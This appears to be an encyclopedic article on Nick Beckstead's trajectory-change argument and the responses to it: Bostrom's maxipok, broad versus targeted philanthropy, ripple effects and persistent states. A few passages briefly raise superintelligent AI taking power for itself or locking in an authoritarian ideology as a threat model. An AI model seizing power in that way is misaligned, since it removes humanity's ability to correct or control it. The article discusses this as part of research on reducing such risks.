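Beckstead agrees that extinction would obviously be worse than a bad social norm that made the future one millionth worse, but he says this is only a weak reason to work on extinction. The size of a problem is how much good it would do to solve it completely, and nobody choosing where to give money or spend a career can expect to do that for such a problem. How much difference they would make depends on how hard the problem is, how many people are already working on it and whether extra resources would help. Part of a smaller problem may also be unusually easy to solve.

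Suppose that one technology creates a 1 percent risk of extinction, and that a bad norm will make the future 0.01 percent worse unless someone changes it. The first problem is about 100 times bigger. But if a foundation's entire budget would remove only a millionth of the extinction risk, it would add one part in 100 million to the value of the future. If the same budget had a 1 percent chance of permanently correcting the norm, it would add one part in a million, about 100 times as much. These figures are invented, and other figures would favor the work on extinction just as strongly, so the comparison has to use estimates for real projects.

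Beckstead gave no estimate of the size of any particular trajectory change short of existential catastrophe, or of the cost of bringing one about. When a commenter complained about this, he replied that he knew of no existential risk organization whose cost-effectiveness had been uncontroversially estimated even to within a factor of 100. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks existing estimates already show that existential risk reduction is the better choice, but it doesn't support pursuing other trajectory changes instead.

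His argument therefore succeeds against step 5 without showing that smaller changes are a better target, which he did not claim. The post says that targeted work on existential risk remains promising and may or may not be the best way to improve the distant future. In the dissertation, he goes further and calls reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive option. People can do it while knowing very little about what the far future will be like. The threats are real, and markets, governments and philanthropists lack strong incentives to deal with them. People who judge by ordinary standards may also neglect a small, hypothetical risk because they think it unimportant. These are arguments about particular opportunities, the kind Beckstead thought step 5 needed.

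Step 6 is also a little stronger than Bostrom's position, since he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which can be sound despite some exceptions. Beckstead's objection is a bigger problem for the effective altruists he was addressing, who thought the size of the stakes determined what they should work on.

### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent the argument to Bostrom before posting it and published Bostrom's e-mailed reply in full below the post. Bostrom began by joking that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it until all that remains is "do what is best" or "maximize expected good", at which point the analytic philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". To find a useful principle, he wrote, one has to look at the world as well as at concepts.

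The joke reflects a real drawback of the broader principle, which gives less specific guidance. People advised to reduce existential risk would look for things that could destroy civilization or ruin it permanently. If they were advised to improve the trajectory instead, they could also work on education, political reform or the protection of dolphins. Still, Beckstead's principle is more specific than "do what is best". It implies that proximate benefits and faster development matter less in themselves than lasting changes of direction, and most people who try to do good do not choose their projects on that basis.

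#### What already counts as existential catastrophe

Bostrom next argued that the concept of existential catastrophe already includes many trajectory changes. If civilization became permanently locked into a radically suboptimal state, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced his 2002 categories of existential risk (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) with four new classes. They differ in whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens if it does. He defined maturity as having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology. In a flawed realization, it reaches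 maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. Only the first class requires extinction by definition, and Bostrom thought the other three were comparably serious.

Bostrom and Beckstead therefore agree that a permanent tyranny could be as serious as extinction, but they differ over permanent changes that are less drastic. Beckstead points out that a lasting change in values or norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth worse without destroying most of its potential. Such a change falls outside Bostrom's definition of existential risk, so maxipok gives no weight to preventing it.

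#### Whether futures divide sharply

The most important part of Bostrom's reply explains when it is safe to ignore changes of that kind. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into two groups, very good and very bad, and less useful if many futures of intermediate quality are about equally plausible. In the second case, people would need "a more complicated calculation".

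Suppose every future is worth either 0 or 100. The only way to raise the expected value is then to make the good outcome more likely, as maxipok recommends. Now suppose instead that humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that the futures without catastrophe vary in quality, with an average value of 70. The expected value is 0.8 × 70 = 56. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 88 percent would increase the expected value to 61.6, and so would keeping that chance at 80 percent and raising the average value to 77. Under maxipok, only the first change counts as an improvement, even though both add the same expected value.

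Bostrom gave two reasons to think that futures might divide sharply. First, extinction is "quite dichotomous", since intelligent life either survives or does not. Second, he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would converge on the best possible path. On this view, a civilization that began with somewhat worse values or institutions than another would gradually correct them, so the early difference would matter little over billions of years.

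The first reason supports only part of what Bostrom needs to show. A civilization either survives or goes extinct, but it does not follow that all surviving civilizations are about equally good. The second reason addresses that question, but Bostrom gave it in half a sentence, without an argument. It has since become central to the debate. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) treats the claim that futures divide sharply as the main defense of maxipok. It illustrates the danger of relying on that claim with the example of a world government that removes a 1 percent risk of extinction but makes the rest of the future 5 percent worse.

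Bostrom also conceded that a fuller analysis should look beyond the simple concept of existential risk. He called reducing the probability of outcomes worse than extinction "obviously important". He added that in some scenarios, humanity's values and ability to coordinate might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome would vary with them. This is close to what Beckstead had argued. How much these complications matter depends partly on unsettled questions about what makes one outcome better than another. Bostrom therefore suggested aiming for a future civilization that people could trust to answer such questions well where possible and otherwise to find widely acceptable compromises. People who disagree about values could still work toward that goal together. He treated the choice between direct and indirect ways of reducing existential risk as a separate matter.

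#### Beckstead's answer

Beckstead agreed that Bostrom had identified a key question, which is whether advanced civilizations might settle into any of a very large range of stable states, or whether those that last long enough might all converge close to the best possible one. The more confident someone is of the second possibility, the more useful the concept of existential risk becomes, and the less reason they have to think about trajectory changes in general. But he thought that only high confidence in convergence would justify step 5. Without it, the astronomical waste argument alone cannot show that reducing existential risk is more important than every other way of improving the trajectory.

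Beckstead did not say how high that confidence would have to be. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that all surviving civilizations converge, so that a reform made today has only a 10 percent chance of lasting. If the reform would make the future 1 percent better by lasting, its expected benefit is one-thousandth of the future's value, which is a thousand times the benefit of the one-in-a-million reduction in risk from Beckstead's example. Being 90 percent confident in convergence reduces the reform's expected value only by a factor of ten, and one change could easily be more than ten times harder to bring about than another. To set aside every such reform because of convergence, someone would need to be far more than 90 percent sure of it, or have separate reasons to think the reforms are very hard to achieve.

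### The exchange over threshold effects

In the comments on the post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended maxipok by arguing that it does not rest on the astronomical waste argument alone. He said it also reflects that, in practice, the main existential risks have thresholds, with acceptable outcomes on one side, disasters on the other, and little in between. One example is Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars, in which the last deaths matter most because they end any chance of recovery.

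Yudkowsky's other main example was superintelligent AI. He thought its designers should build a system that could work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully, rather than try to write down a complete list of good values. If they succeeded, the system would be powerful enough to correct most of the bad institutions it inherited, and it would matter little whether its designers had been slightly better people. If they failed, nearly all the value of the future would be lost, and nobody could correct the mistake. He called this a "pass-fail test". On this view, small improvements to social norms matter only if they affect whether humanity passes.

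Beckstead replied that his post was about Bostrom's argument, and that he had not tried to evaluate Yudkowsky's case for working on AI. He agreed that some important scenarios have thresholds, including extinction and perhaps the creation of a superintelligent system of the kind Yudkowsky described. But he thought more gradual changes could matter a great deal in other possible futures, such as a decentralized world of markets and democracies, or futures nobody had yet imagined. If Yudkowsky's predictions about AI were correct, the future would divide sharply, as Bostrom's reply required. Beckstead and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mostly about what the future would be like, and neither offered much evidence in the thread.

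Yudkowsky also argued that once at least one project to reduce existential risk was good enough to beat the alternatives, people could keep the choice simple by comparing all projects only by their effects on existential risk. Another commenter objected that this ignores the projects' other effects, and Beckstead agreed. Suppose one project reduces the risk of extinction by 10 in a million and has no other lasting effect. A second reduces it by 9 in a million and also makes a surviving future 5 millionths better. If the remaining risk is small, the first adds 10 millionths to the value of the future and the second adds nearly 14, but someone who looked only at existential risk would choose the first.

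## Broad and targeted ways of shaping the far future

Beckstead proposed comparing projects by all their lasting effects, which would require knowing their indirect effects as well as the intended ones. He calls these indirect effects ripple effects. If a doctor cures a child's blindness, for example, the parents have more free time, the school spends less on teaching, and the child grows up to do more productive work. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. If the ripples continue for long enough, they could matter far more than the cure itself.

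Economists assume something similar when they discount future benefits because resources can grow in the meantime. Beckstead points out that many economies have grown steadily for about 200 years, and that extra resources at the start would plausibly have grown at a similar rate. At 2 percent a year, an extra $100 would have become more than $5,000. The example shows how an indirect benefit could become larger than a direct one, though we can't infer from two centuries of growth that ripples will last for millions of years.

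Some good deeds probably have much smaller ripple effects than others. Beckstead contrasts hospice care and anesthetics for animals with improvements to people's computers. He had also come to believe that reducing suffering on factory farms mattered much less relative to other causes than he used to think. He explained why in an August 2013 online lecture for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group. According to GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, he said preventing animal suffering is important in its own right, but animals do not make decisions that change the course of civilization. Helping them could therefore have large long-run effects only through people, for example by changing people's values or making food production more efficient.

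### From asteroids to education

Beckstead places ways of influencing the far future on a spectrum from targeted to broad. People using targeted approaches aim for specific effects, such as deflecting an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth, while those using broad approaches rely on ripple effects they cannot foresee, such as those of improving education for talented young people. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future and telling powerful people why the far future matters fall somewhere in between. The broadest approach might be to help people alive today as much as possible, or to make economies grow faster.

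Anyone who accepts that the far future matters most but still judges charities by their proximate benefits is in effect favoring broad approaches. They assume that the ripple effects of ordinary good works do more for the far future than the best targeted projects. Beckstead thought nobody knew whether this was true. If it is, his thesis would change people's priorities less than it first appears to, but it would still give them a reason to look for causes with unusually large ripple effects.

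Most people who cited the astronomical waste argument worked near the targeted end. Beckstead thought that taking smaller trajectory changes into account should move them somewhat toward broad approaches, because these changes are hard to predict. Researchers can list the main threats to human survival and study how to reduce each one, but they cannot list all the norms, laws and traditions that might leave the future slightly better or worse. For example, nobody alive at the time could have predicted the effects of Jesus's life. People could see that the US Constitution would matter for a long time, but they would have struggled to say in advance which provisions would turn out best.

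In the May 2013 post, Beckstead concluded from these cases that the worse people are at predicting something their plans depend on, the less those plans should rely on specific predictions about it. He therefore suggested improving education, parenting, science and political systems, and spreading humanitarian values. Each might produce many small improvements that nobody could name beforehand. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, took a similar view in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead*. Responding to examples in which climate change or a slightly flawed AI leaves the future 1 percent worse forever, he said that placing great value on a 1 percent improvement seemed to favor working toward "broad empowerment".

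This argument also assumes that people who are wiser, better educated or more humane tend to make better choices, even though nobody knows which choices they will face. Without that assumption, if nobody can predict which changes will last, a broad project could cause bad ones as easily as good ones. The assumption is plausible, but it is still a prediction about the far future. A commenter on the post asked what foreseeable influence the twelfth-century theologian Peter Abelard had on modern values. Beckstead replied that he had explicitly claimed such effects would be unpredictable. His answer is consistent, but it leaves him without an example of a broad effort whose good effects people could have expected to last.

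Beckstead saw serious problems with both targeted and broad approaches. Highly targeted plans are often speculative and involve many steps that are hard to carry out. People working on AI risk or geoengineering, he wrote, often have little sense of whether they are making valuable progress. Broad plans seem less speculative, but they rest on unstated assumptions about how ordinary good works affect the trajectory, and the size of those effects is extremely hard to estimate. He concluded only that people who wanted to shape the far future should take broad approaches more seriously than they did.

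### What one year of faster development is worth

In the dissertation, Beckstead tried to estimate one ripple effect of many good deeds, a very slight speedup in development. He considered this speedup much less valuable in itself than reducing existential risk, but it might also change that risk.

He imagines that over the next 100 years there is a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers. If they fight, there is a 1 percent chance that the war becomes a major nuclear war, and if it does, a 1 percent chance that humanity dies out. The risk of extinction by this route is

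0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1 million.

Now suppose that the world develops faster and gets through this dangerous period in 99 years. The chance of war falls by 1 percent of its original value, because there is one year fewer in which a war could start. The reduction in extinction risk is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million.

A one-in-100-million reduction in extinction risk, multiplied by Beckstead's 10 billion expected years, is worth 100 expected years of civilization. Reaching every later stage of development a year sooner is worth about one year of progress, so the effect on extinction risk could matter much more than the faster progress itself.

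The calculation assumes that the danger ends when civilization reaches some level of development. Beckstead argues that if a long future is possible at all, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk of destruction in any century is extremely small. Better political institutions or very effective surveillance might achieve this, and faster development would bring them sooner. He adds that faster development could also lead people to start tracking dangerous asteroids earlier and make them less likely to run out of some vital resource before they learned to do without it.

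He also accepted that someone else might find reasons why faster development would increase existential risk, and calculate that gaining a year would mean losing 100 expected years. But he thought it unlikely that the effects in both directions would cancel out almost exactly.

One change to his example would turn the gain into a loss. Suppose governments need time to learn how to control each new weapon, and getting through the period in 99 years leaves them less prepared. If this raised the chance of war by 1 percent of its original value overall, the same multiplication would give a loss of 100 years. In *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, Wiblin (2016) explains that faster progress helps if there is a fixed risk every year until people invent a solution, but may do harm if the risk grows with the speed of change.

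Robert Wiblin, who worked at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, thought economic growth clearly makes people safer from natural disasters, but that most of the risk comes from people, and growth also increases their power to do harm. He used the Soviet Union as an example. It industrialized extremely quickly from the late 1920s, which improved many people's health and education and helped them escape poverty, but also gave Stalin a much larger economy and allowed him to build nuclear weapons soon after the United States. Wiblin therefore recommended speeding up selected kinds of progress, such as international cooperation and concern for everyone's welfare, ahead of dangerous technology.

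Wiblin's objection applies to any broad approach that works mainly by making people richer or more capable. If economic growth could either raise or lower existential risk, a large ripple effect is not enough reason to support an approach.

### General capacities and unforeseen challenges

Beckstead returned to the comparison on 13 July 2013 in a talk to the Centre for Effective Altruism, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. In the abstract, he described targeted work as focusing on "specific pivotal challenges and opportunities" and broad work as increasing humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones. His dissertation had instead defined broad approaches by their reliance on benefits that nobody could foresee. The talk's definition makes broad work easier to plan, because people can assess whether a society has become better at handling problems.

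When Muehlhauser interviewed him that month, Beckstead named five factors that often seemed to determine how well humanity handles a challenge:

- how well placed people are to cooperate
- how intelligent individuals are
- how good their tools are, including computers, software and concepts
- how easily they can get information
- how good their motives are

Sometimes the abilities of a few people matter most, and Beckstead gave the examples of heads of state and the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. But those people are often hard to identify beforehand, which is a reason to improve the factors across a whole society. The factors also affect one another and depend on economic and technological progress in ways he thought economists and historians could help explain.

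To find out which broad efforts work, Beckstead proposed studying many of the unprecedented challenges that civilization had faced. Researchers would ask how well people coped with each one and why, which efforts helped, and what else could plausibly have helped. He thought this could also indicate where on the spectrum from broad to targeted efforts people should work. Such a study could supply evidence that his arguments lacked. However, it would measure success over decades or centuries, so someone would still have to argue that coping well with one challenge improves civilization's path over millions of years.

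That November, he and the researcher Carl Shulman advised a philanthropist who had asked what they would do if money were no constraint. *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy* (Beckstead and Shulman, 2013) listed five causes to investigate first. Global catastrophic risk was the most targeted. The others were immigration reform, better forecasting, research into how science works, and organizations that help donors and others do good more effectively. Beckstead and Shulman valued forecasting partly because it would help with many challenges. They singled out work against catastrophes that could destroy humanity for its "unusually clear and positive connection" with long-run outcomes, a connection that ordinary economic growth may lack.

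### Muehlhauser's case for work on AI

Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued for the targeted end of the spectrum in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (June 2013). He accepted Beckstead's conclusion that the trajectory matters most and applied it to machine superintelligence, which he thought was probably inevitable. Such a system could become powerful enough for its values to override every other trend, so he concluded that nearly all our effects on the far future would come through our effects on how people develop it. That would make research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with stable and humane goals, an unusually predictable way to change the trajectory.

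He compared the situation to sending a probe to settle distant solar systems that the expansion of the universe will soon put out of reach. After the launch, nothing people do on Earth can affect those systems. Events before the launch can affect them only by changing what the probe contains.

Beckstead suggested a more formal version of this argument, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
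2. That future depends much more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. Therefore, there is a very strong presumption in favor of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. Therefore, there is a very strong presumption in favor of Friendly AI research.

Muehlhauser thought step 4 was the most doubtful and the least studied. He listed several alternatives to Friendly AI research, some of them broad, including AI strategy research, better technological forecasting, improving science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality. Even if everything that matters has to go into the probe, its contents depend on how well educated its engineers are, how honest their institutions are, and whether their governments are at peace. The first three steps show at most that people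 should judge projects by their effects on AI, and a broad project could still have the best effects.

He suggested that correcting iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands of additional world-class thinkers two generations later, who could help humanity get through a dangerous century. He did not think this was likely and meant it only as an illustration. In a comment on Beckstead's post, he recalled someone telling him that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, would do more for the development of superintelligence through ripple effects than direct work on AI. He found this implausible but admitted that people understood little about ripple effects, or about how research like MIRI's would affect the world.

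A program that takes two generations to produce its thinkers cannot influence an AI system built 20 years from now. The sooner people expect superintelligence to arrive, the stronger the case for targeted work, or at least for broad work that brings quick results.

### Steps and paths

By 2015 people were using "broad" and "narrow" (another word for "targeted") in several senses. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?*, listed six. A narrow plan might involve a long chain of events, have only a few ways to succeed, work in only one possible future, or depend on many steps that could easily fail. The last two senses concern where in the chain the weak steps come and whether the number of routes starts small and grows or starts large and shrinks.

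In *Comment on 'What is a 'broad intervention''*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) suggested using separate words for the two most important differences. He called a plan direct if it has few causal steps and indirect if it has many, and narrow if it has few causal paths to its goal and broad if it has many. According to the EA Forum's entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, handing out bed nets saves lives in a few steps and by one path (people install the nets, which keep mosquitoes from biting them), whereas promoting peace could reduce existential risk by countless paths, each with many steps.

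A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose a plan has ten steps in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success if the previous one succeeds. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If a second plan has five such chains and needs only one to succeed, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁵, or about 43 percent, assuming the chains are independent. If all five depend on the same election result, the extra chains help much less.

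Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of plans that are both indirect and narrow, because one mistake in the reasoning could make the whole plan worthless. He also thought people should demand more evidence for direct, narrow projects. Their effects are easier to measure, so requiring evidence does not rule out good projects, though it might for broad ones.

Wiblin was less willing to assume that broad plans are safe. He wrote that their supporters usually ignore major uncertainty about whether the later effects are good or bad. Having many paths to better forecasting is no advantage if better forecasting is harmful. He also noted that most real plans have both narrow and broad parts. Someone who lobbies for a new education policy, for example, has to get one law passed, but the policy may then do good in many ways. A narrow plan can still be the better choice if its success would do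 enough good to make up for its lower chance of working.

Whether a plan is broad or targeted also depends on its purpose. Wiblin listed the Against Malaria Foundation among the broader choices when the aim is to empower people in general, whereas the EA Forum treats bed nets as a narrow way to save lives. Donors can check whether nets reduce malaria, but those who buy them to improve the far future are relying on a long chain of later effects that no malaria trial can measure.

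### The argument from the past

Several writers defended broad approaches by imagining how people in earlier centuries might have tried to help the future. In Beckstead's version, quoted in the EA Forum entry, someone in 1500 reads a novel that describes a telephone and decides to help later generations communicate quickly over long distances. He knows almost nothing about how telephones might work, so drafting designs would be of little use. He would do better to become a teacher or to oppose political and religious threats to science, which would help later people invent the telephone.

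The essayist Gwern Branwen describes an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the destruction of humanity, so he spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. His research achieves nothing, but ordinary work, investment or scientific discovery might have contributed a little to the growth that eventually paid for vaccines and space programs. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), Brian Tomasik recommends actions that seem likely to do good across many scenarios. He thought an altruist in 1800 could not have guessed which specific issue would matter most centuries later, but might have seen the value of peace, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone involved.

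These examples are persuasive about targets centuries away but less relevant to threats that already exist. Astronomers could begin tracking asteroids without guessing what science would discover in 300 years. The examples are also thought experiments, not a record of how broad and targeted projects performed, and they were chosen with knowledge of how history turned out. The scientific progress that the man in 1500 should have supported eventually led to nuclear weapons as well as vaccines.

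The EA Forum entry summarizes two replies that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020). He argued that comparisons with earlier centuries can mislead because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. People in 1500 could do little to target the main risks to humanity, but people today can work on the technologies that cause them. Ord also pointed out that broad efforts receive tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted ones. If each additional dollar usually does less good than the one before, the next dollar for a broad cause starts at a very large disadvantage.

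Ord's point about funding is strong for education or economic growth as a whole, on which governments spend huge sums, but weaker for small, neglected projects that improve general capacities. Wiblin observed in his 2016 talk that many teenagers want to end poverty but few dream of improving forecasts in the intelligence services. A broad project like that may face as little competition for money and talent as a targeted one.

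### Saving lives in rich and poor countries

The most controversial passage of Beckstead's dissertation is about ripple effects. He wrote that saving lives in poor countries may have much smaller ripple effects than saving and improving lives in rich ones, because richer countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. It now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

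Three months after he submitted it, Beckstead made a more cautious claim in the online lecture. As GCRI quotes him, making someone in a rich country 10 percent happier may have much larger environmental, technological and political consequences, "whether you think they are positive or negative". A larger effect is better only if it is good, so if faster innovation increases existential risk, the same reasoning could favor saving the life in the poor country.

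The passage became well known in 2021, when the philosopher Émile P. Torres quoted it in essays attacking longtermism. Torres presented it as evidence that longtermists would favor people in rich countries over people in poor ones.

In the same passage, Beckstead wrote that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving lives in rich and poor countries is about equally important if the people benefit by similar amounts. His claim was about the further effects of saving a life, not its value to the person saved. It also set aside cost, since it applied only "other things being equal." If it cost 100 times as much to save a life in a rich country, the total benefit would have to be more than 100 times as great to justify spending the money there. Beckstead and Shulman suspected that health and income gains cost less in developing countries. They concluded that considering long-run effects makes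 for "a closer contest" between aid aimed at those gains and efforts to improve economic output or institutions, but they did not say that the aid loses.

This does not fully answer Torres's objection. Someone who believed that the ripple effects were large and good enough would have reason to move help from poorer people to richer ones, even while valuing everyone equally. Beckstead said he was setting aside questions of justice, which many critics would want to raise first. Differences in productivity also depend partly on where people live. In the same article, he and Shulman argued that many workers from poor countries could produce much more if they moved to rich ones. On that view, letting more people migrate could bring the ripple effects without giving priority to those who are already well off.

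There is also little evidence that the difference lasts. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad notes that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill discuss how later consequences could reverse a comparison between two deworming programs, but only over decades. He says Beckstead's dissertation suggests that effects on the far future might decide between public health programs. This view is an example of what Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call the expansive form of longtermism. A worker's productivity may affect a country's economy for decades, but to support Beckstead's claim, it would have to predictably affect civilization's path for far longer.

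### From philosophy to grantmaking

Beckstead later became a program officer at Open Philanthropy, which funds charitable projects and research on a large scale. When Wiblin (2017) interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, he was dividing his time mainly between grants for biology and grants to support effective altruists, including those working on existential risk. The largest science grants and investments by then had gone to work that was not aimed at preventing extinction: Target Malaria, which studies genetic ways to eliminate the disease, the meat-substitute company Impossible Foods, and a neuroscience laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

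According to the summary published with the interview, he had become less skeptical of targeted changes. He still saw value in better judgment, wiser collective decisions and better values, because people will eventually have to decide how to use the resources of a very large civilization. But he was unsure which of these to pursue or how. He found the case for preventing global catastrophes "a lot more robust and straightforward", since a catastrophe could kill everyone or badly damage whatever came afterward.

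He went further when Wiblin (2018) interviewed him on stage in *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)*. He said effective altruists should have moved into long-term causes "more boldly" and sooner. He included himself among those who could have done so, and he regretted that they had not spent more money earlier on building up work on AI. He thought the case for it was already good enough then, although progress in AI had since made the subject more tangible. They had hesitated partly because the work seemed so strange and they wondered what other people would think.

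Wiblin recalled that some people had argued that the usual ways of reducing poverty or helping animals were also the best ways to help the long-term future, which had struck him as a rationalization. Beckstead guessed that reducing poverty does have a positive long-term effect, but donating to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation would not be his "leading guess" for the best way to improve the far future. He now mainly prioritized global catastrophic risks. He estimated that work on AI and biosecurity was also among the cheapest ways to save lives, so he did not think its value depended on the astronomical waste argument.

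Beckstead still saw value in broad skills. He wanted more people to study forecasting with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose methods had done well in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Wiblin asked whether improving decisions in this way was too indirect. Beckstead replied that people who cared most about AI and biosecurity could use the same methods to make forecasts about those subjects.

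## How later writers defined and modelled trajectory changes

### Better lives without extra lives

Critics often complained that the astronomical waste argument depends on debatable claims about the value of creating extra people. In 2014 Beckstead offered what he called a "relatively atheoretical" version, which concerns how well future people live rather than how many there are. He started from a case of Parfit's in which a community can either conserve its resources or deplete them. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. Most people think this is a reason to conserve, and they can think so even if they don't believe it is good to add happy people to the world.

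If conservation would affect 100 times as many future people, it seems 100 times as important. Beckstead generalized this into a Principle of Scale, which says that, other things being equal, ensuring that N people have better lives than whoever would otherwise be in their position is N times better than doing so for one person. The principle implies that if the future will contain astronomically many people and we can improve their lives, doing so matters far more than any short-term benefit. Beckstead admitted he had no argument that the principle holds for very large numbers, but he saw no good reason for it to fail.

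He worded the principle awkwardly because our choices also affect who is born. If a community depletes its resources instead of conserving them, people will have different jobs and live in different towns, so they will meet different partners and have children at different times. After a few generations, no one alive would have existed under conservation. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, it is then hard to say what was wrong with depletion.

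The same problem arises for every trajectory change, because anything that alters how people live for millions of years will also alter which people exist. Beckstead's argument therefore won't persuade someone who accepts that conservation doesn't matter. He aims it at people who think better lives are an improvement whoever lives them, but see no value in extra lives.

Their position is hard to state consistently. Suppose Ann would have a life worth 50 units, and Beth, if born in her place, would have one worth 80. By the Principle of Scale, the world with Beth is better. But if adding a person leaves a world exactly as good as before, the worlds with Ann and with Beth are each exactly as good as the world with neither, and therefore as good as each other. Someone could avoid this contradiction by denying that worlds with different numbers of people can be ranked so precisely, but that requires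 some of the theory Beckstead hoped to do without. The Principle of Scale also compares people in the same positions, so it can't be used to evaluate a trajectory change that makes the population larger or smaller.

In *How to neglect the long term* (2023), Wilkinson used cases like depletion to prove that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds alone must accept a moral theory with severe problems. He thought longtermism's opponents would do better to dispute its factual claims, such as that we can affect the far future.

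Beckstead restated his main argument in a 2019 chapter, "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future." According to Greaves and Tarsney, its thesis is the same as the dissertation's. The abstract on PhilPeople is more directly about choosing projects. According to the abstract, the best available projects get most of their expected value from their long-run effects. Beckstead was still using "trajectory change" in its wide sense, since he listed reducing the risk of extinction alongside "other" beneficial trajectory changes.

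### Four classes of trajectory

Beckstead's graphs have no particular shape. Seth Baum of GCRI and 13 co-authors tried to describe the shapes they might take. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, defined a long-term trajectory as the path civilization takes over the whole period in which it could continue to exist. They included any civilization that descends from the current human population, even if robots run it. They sorted trajectories into four classes:

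- On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly like today's into the distant future.
- On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm it.
- On a technological transformation trajectory, radical inventions put it on a fundamentally different course.
- On an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth.

The classes can overlap, since a new technology could lead to a catastrophe or to space travel. Baum and his co-authors thought the status quo was the least likely to last. The rapid changes under way suggest that civilization will transform itself or die out long before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

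Their work on catastrophes shows why it can be hard to tell whether an event has changed the trajectory. If a disaster kills most people but the survivors rebuild, the line on the graph dips and then recovers. Whether they rebuild depends partly on how many survivors live close enough together to have children. Published estimates of the smallest population that could last range from 150 to 40,000. Rebuilding may also depend on the climate. People have probably been intelligent enough to farm for about 300,000 years, but agriculture began only in the current warm period, the last of three in that time. If survivors lost farming and failed to recover it quickly, they might have to wait for another suitable period. The researchers warned, however, that three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

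Baum and colleagues also asked what a total utilitarian who cares equally about all times should prioritize. They thought a case could be made for preventing extinction, preventing a permanent collapse, bringing about better technology or space settlement sooner, or, if nobody can predictably change the trajectory, simply helping people now. They criticized earlier writers, including Beckstead, for choosing among these priorities without much empirical study of the trajectories. Their classes of trajectories make such a study easier to organize, but don't measure how much better one trajectory is than another.

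### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill needed a reason to expect that some effects of our actions will last. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they define a persistent state as a condition of the world that, once reached, we can expect to continue for an extremely long time. We can then affect the far future if four things are true:

1. There are at least two persistent states, and one is much better than another.
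2. The world is not in any of them yet.
3. It might settle into one of them in the foreseeable future.
4. We can change the probability that it settles into a better one.

Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humans will almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also treat humanity's continued existence as a persistent state. Their main examples of persistent states without extinction involve superintelligent AI, which could take power for itself or keep an authoritarian ideology in place. The population might be enormous in either case, so the loss would come from how well its members lived.

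They estimated the value of work on these dangers by assuming at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the next century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert 1 percent of such catastrophes. The spending would then reduce the risk by

0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

On their lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, that is as good as saving a billion lives, or 100 lives for every $100 spent. Mosquito nets save about 0.025 lives per $100. Their two assumptions about AI were not based on hard data, and they chose figures they considered highly conservative.

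This calculation supports some trajectory changes other than preventing extinction, but only very large ones. Greaves and MacAskill counted catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, which Bostrom would already have called existential. The idea of a persistent state could also apply to a constitution or social norm that left the future 1 percent worse, but they did not estimate the value of changing such a constitution or norm.

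### Significance, persistence and contingency

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) gave general readers a way to judge smaller changes. He assesses the long-term value of bringing about a state of affairs by three factors. Its significance is the average value it adds while it lasts, and its persistence is how long it lasts. Its contingency is how much it depended on a few particular actions and would not have come about anyway. The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not. The extinction of the glyptodonts, huge relatives of the armadillo that people hunted until about 12,000 years ago, is extremely persistent but probably not very contingent. MacAskill guesses that if one group of hunters had spared the last of them, another would have killed them later.

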